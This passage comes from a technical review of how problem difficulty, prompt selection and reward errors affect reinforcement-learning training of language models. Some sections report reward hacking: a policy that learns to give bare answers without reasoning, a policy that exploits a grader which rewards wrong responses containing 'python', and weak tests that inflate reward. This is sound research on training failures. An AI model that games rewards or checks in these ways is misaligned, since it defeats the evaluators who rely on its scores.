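| Hard@2 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 19.4 |
| Hard@4 | 32.6 | 37.7 | 20.7 |
| Hard@8 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

Adding harder problems that the model could occasionally solve raised the average at every step on all three models. Problems that stayed unsolved helped much less. After training on Hard@8, the smaller Qwen model scored one point above its untrained level and the larger one scored slightly below its own. On both Qwen models, the average fell steadily as the subset became harder, although the study describes the results on hard subsets as unstable. They were unstable on individual benchmarks and on the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek results are weak evidence either way, because no subset improved that model.

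The results don't strongly support removing the hardest problems from a mixed dataset. Medium@8 beat the full dataset by only 0.5 and 1.0 points on the Qwen models, and one AIME problem changes these averages by 0.7 points. The study also reports a second set of scores for the smaller model trained on the full dataset, averaging 36.7 instead of 37.6, so the noise is about as large as Medium@8's lead.

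The poor result for hard@8 also depends on the number of rollouts. With eight per prompt, most of these problems produce no gradient at first, which wastes much of the budget. The model might learn more from the same problems under a method that gives hard prompts more rollouts, such as *Reinforce-Ada*.

### One problem at a time

The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model 30 times, each time on a single problem, using ten problems each from easy@8, medium@8 and hard@8. The untrained model averaged 31.1% in this comparison. The runs on easy problems ended between 33.4% and 36.2%, those on medium problems between 33.9% and 37.6%, and those on hard problems between 26.0% and 39.8%.

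On three of the ten hard problems, the policy never earned a reward, and those runs ended within two points of the untrained model. In the other seven runs, the policy learned to solve its training problem at least 98% of the time, but the effect on other problems ranged from very good to very bad. The best of all 30 runs used a hard problem, although the policy was already solving it 43% of the time when training began. The original eight attempts at that problem probably all failed by chance, which happens about 1% of the time at that success rate.

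In one harmful run, the problem was to find an angle in a geometry diagram. The policy answered 40 without any reasoning. The answer was correct, so the grader gave it full reward, and GRPO made such responses more likely. Over 58 training steps, the average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, with most of the fall in the first 20 steps. Accuracy dropped from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC and from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500. Responses shortened before accuracy fell, so the study recommends watching response length as an early warning.

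Training on a single problem makes this failure more likely, because a policy that has memorised the answer can earn reward without reasoning. In an ordinary run, thousands of other problems would still reward reasoning. But policies trained on a single easy or medium problem could also memorise the answer, and none of them ended below the untrained average.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many components. Medium problems strengthened the most reasoning-related components and weakened relatively few. Hard problems also strengthened many, but weakened more than the other two kinds did.

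Rewriting hard problems made them more useful for training. The researchers replaced a number in each problem with an unknown, supplied the original answer, and asked for the missing number. For example, a problem asking what three dozen eggs cost at 50 cents each could become one that gives the total of 18 dollars and asks how many dozen there were. Training on the rewritten hard@8 problems brought the average to 36.9%, five points above training on the originals. Some of that gain may come from variety, since each problem could yield several new ones. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn from a rewritten problem even when the original is too hard.

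### When the hardest tenth works best

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ranked training problems by the untrained model's success rate, then trained with GRPO on a tenth of them, keeping the number of rollouts and updates equal. Gains in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
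|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

The hardest tenth also did best on a task of tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. The large differences were between the easiest problems and everything else. On GSM8K, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by only one to five points, so avoiding solved problems mattered more than choosing the hardest ones.

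The two studies define "hard" differently. Pikus and colleagues rank problems by difficulty within GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, many of which their models could sometimes solve. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest tenth, 34% of steps had mixed rewards and so produced a gradient, compared with 19% for the random tenth and 4% for the easiest. Hard@8 is drawn from a harder dataset and contains only problems with no success in eight attempts. Many problems in the hardest tenth of GSM8K would have counted as medium in that study.

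The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which started much lower on GSM8K, support this reading. Even its easiest tenth produced a gradient in 21% of steps, and gains ranged only from 36.5 points for the easiest tenth to 40.3 for the hardest. Across all models and subsets, the share of steps with a gradient explained about two thirds of the variation in improvement.

### Choosing intermediate success rates

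If useful prompts are those with mixed results, a trainer can select them directly. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) ranks prompts by their learnability, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is the same reward variance that BMC uses, and it is highest when $p$ is 50%.

The justification starts from a small gradient step with learning rate $\beta$, which raises the expected reward by about $\beta\|\nabla J\|^2$. For a policy gradient that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, Foster and colleagues show that, under an assumption about correlations between tokens,

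$$\|\nabla J\|^2 \le C\,p(1-p)$$

where $C$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities of the responses. A prompt with low learnability therefore can't produce much improvement in one step. The bound doesn't guarantee that a prompt with high learnability will. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* supplies a lower bound on the learning signal that is also proportional to $p(1-p)$. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes the dependence on $p$ from Foster and colleagues' bound.

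Noise is another reason to avoid prompts with success rates near 0 or 1. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio gets much worse towards both extremes. In the simplest case, the squared ratio is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the number of rollouts, where $p$ is the success rate. A prompt solved 1% of the time would then need about 25 times as many rollouts as one solved half the time for the same ratio.

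At each training step, LILO draws a pool of prompts, usually four times as large as the batch, tries each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest learnability. *DAPO* only removes prompts with identical rewards, whereas LILO also prefers a 50% success rate to 10%. Results with small models were:

| Algorithm and training data | Final accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
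|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1 | 21.8 | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1 | 53.2 | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8 | 24.9 | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2 | 55.9 | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, mixed mathematics | 35.5 | 37.1 | 1.5 times |

VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates the value of partial answers from extra rollouts. The last column compares how many steps each method took to reach the best accuracy achieved without LILO. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps because LILO's extra sampling makes each step longer. A PPO step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so 2.5 times fewer steps means about half the time.

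LILO's choice of prompts changes as the policy improves. On MATH, it first selected problems with short solutions and gradually moved to longer ones. This differs from Dai and colleagues' *Harder Is Better*, which gives more weight to a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time than to one it solves 90% of the time. It also differs from a worst-group method, since LILO would select few prompts from a domain where the policy succeeds only 1% of the time until training on other prompts had raised that rate.

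A prompt can have a high learnability score even when the policy can't learn anything from it. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking whether a coin has just landed heads or tails. The policy will always be right half the time, so the prompt gets the highest possible score. LILO also did little for a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, even though it found plenty of prompts with mixed results.

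### Learning some problems at the expense of others

Extra training on one set of prompts can also harm others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this negative interference. Suppose the policy takes a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$, which has advantage $A$. The log-probability of response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

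$$\eta\,A\;\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y' \mid x')$$

If the gradients for two correct responses point in opposing directions, making one response more likely makes the other less likely. If each update lowered the second response's log-probability by 0.01, its probability would fall to about 37% of its original value after 100 updates.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the run they analyse in detail, average accuracy on four benchmarks kept rising, but pass@256 fell below the untrained model's level after about 300 steps and continued to fall. The policy became more reliable on some problems while losing the ability to solve others even with 256 attempts. Correct solutions from the untrained model also became steadily less likely under the policy. Across pairs of checkpoints, this decline correlated strongly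 with the fall in pass@128.

They attribute the pattern to the policy training on its own samples. It produces many correct responses to reinforce on problems it already solves often, while rare solutions seldom appear in the samples. In one case, the policy gradually switched from writing code to reasoning in ordinary language, which had been more accurate on the training problems, although code had been more accurate on the Minerva benchmark.

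Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems for which the policy's most probable response is wrong. It also replaces the usual KL penalty with one that penalises the policy for making the original model's responses unlikely. On Minerva, results for the 7B model in percent were:

| Method | Average accuracy | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| SELF | 30.4 | 71.7 |

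On the smaller Qwen model, SELF had slightly lower average accuracy than GRPO on all four benchmarks but higher coverage. These results support giving more effort to harder prompts if the policy can sometimes solve them. But SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

Pass@256 matters little to a user who takes the first answer, and it can count lucky guesses as successes. It matters more for further training, because a problem the policy no longer solves produces no gradient.

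### Wrong rewards on hard prompts

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, a grader without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In that case, a low measured success rate is partly due to the grader's errors.

Even a constant grader error rate has a larger effect on hard prompts. Suppose a grader accepts all correct responses and 2% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, 98% of the rewarded responses are correct. If it solves the prompt 1% of the time, only about a third are. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone rewarded response whether it is correct or not.

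Whether this ruins training depends on the kind of error. If errors are otherwise random, subtracting the mean reward leaves the expected update scaled by 1 minus the sum of the grader's two error rates, the same factor as in the analysis of contrastive rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts slower learning when this factor is positive, no learning at zero and collapse below zero. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing the rewards for up to 15% of rollout sets lowered performance by less than two points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

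Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) rewarded wrong responses that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the false reward appeared only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit it. The policy is more likely to learn such exploits on hard prompts, because its genuine attempts there seldom earn a reward.

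Wrong reference answers cause a different problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in a dataset were correct. Earlier work had used that dataset to argue that training tolerates noise. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the remaining wrong answers, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean data. With half the answers wrong, several improved algorithms, including DAPO, did no better than ordinary GRPO.

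The kind of wrong reference answer also determines whether a prompt looks hard. When the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, it tended to repeat them, so its average reward in training was 149% higher than on clean data. A difficulty-based method would treat such prompts as easy and reduce their weight. Random numbers used as reference answers make prompts look hard, because the policy almost never matches them. Training on random numbers was even worse, leaving the model's accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. Flipped preference labels cause similar problems in robust optimisation.

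Weak tests also make prompts look easier than they are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports training small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original three or so tests per task or about 100 stricter ones. The two versions had equal compute and five repeated runs. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the stricter tests. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs were faulty, while the rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons. The share of false rewards didn't grow over 400 steps, so the policy apparently hadn't learned to exploit the weak tests.

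A trainer can check prompts that the model keeps failing before giving them more weight. Sampling several hundred rollouts can reveal a rare success, and a stronger model can recheck the reference answer, as GPT-5 Pro did for Zhu and Kang. Neither check is fully reliable, but both provide information that eight failed attempts do not.

### Stable training and useful learning

A smooth reward curve doesn't show that the policy has learned something useful elsewhere. These studies measured the two outcomes in different ways:

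| Work | Behaviour during training | Performance on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Reward, KL divergence, response length | Five mathematics benchmarks |
| Pikus and colleagues | Accuracy curves, share of steps with a gradient | New problems of the same kinds, 15 AIME problems |
| Foster and colleagues | Accuracy curves, learnability of selected prompts | Unseen mathematics tests, one of which includes physics |
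| Nguyen and colleagues | Entropy, likelihood of earlier solutions | Four mathematics benchmarks, with one and many attempts |
| Zhu and Kang | Reward, entropy, response length | Mathematics benchmarks, including two newer than the model |
| Zhang | Training reward, share of false rewards | New programming tasks |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. SELF kept it higher than GRPO did. In Zhu and Kang's work, wrong answers lowered it by 9% and made responses 5% to 24% shorter. But Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training. Accuracy on the training problems can also mislead. In Foster and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, it approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO didn't change the ratio between the two.

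The evidence for generalisation is narrow. Pikus and colleagues report that only training on the hardest tenth improved results on AIME 2025, but the improvement was from five problems solved to six, with eight attempts at each. Foster and colleagues have stronger evidence, with gains on both unseen test sets for all four combinations of algorithm (PPO or VinePPO) and dataset (MATH or GSM8K). Apart from the physics questions, these tests cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether extra effort on hard mathematics would help or harm a weak domain such as law.

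Training a model on one task can affect its abilities on very different tasks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, uncorrected reward errors reduced a Llama model's accuracy on a general science test from 73.9% to 43.9%.
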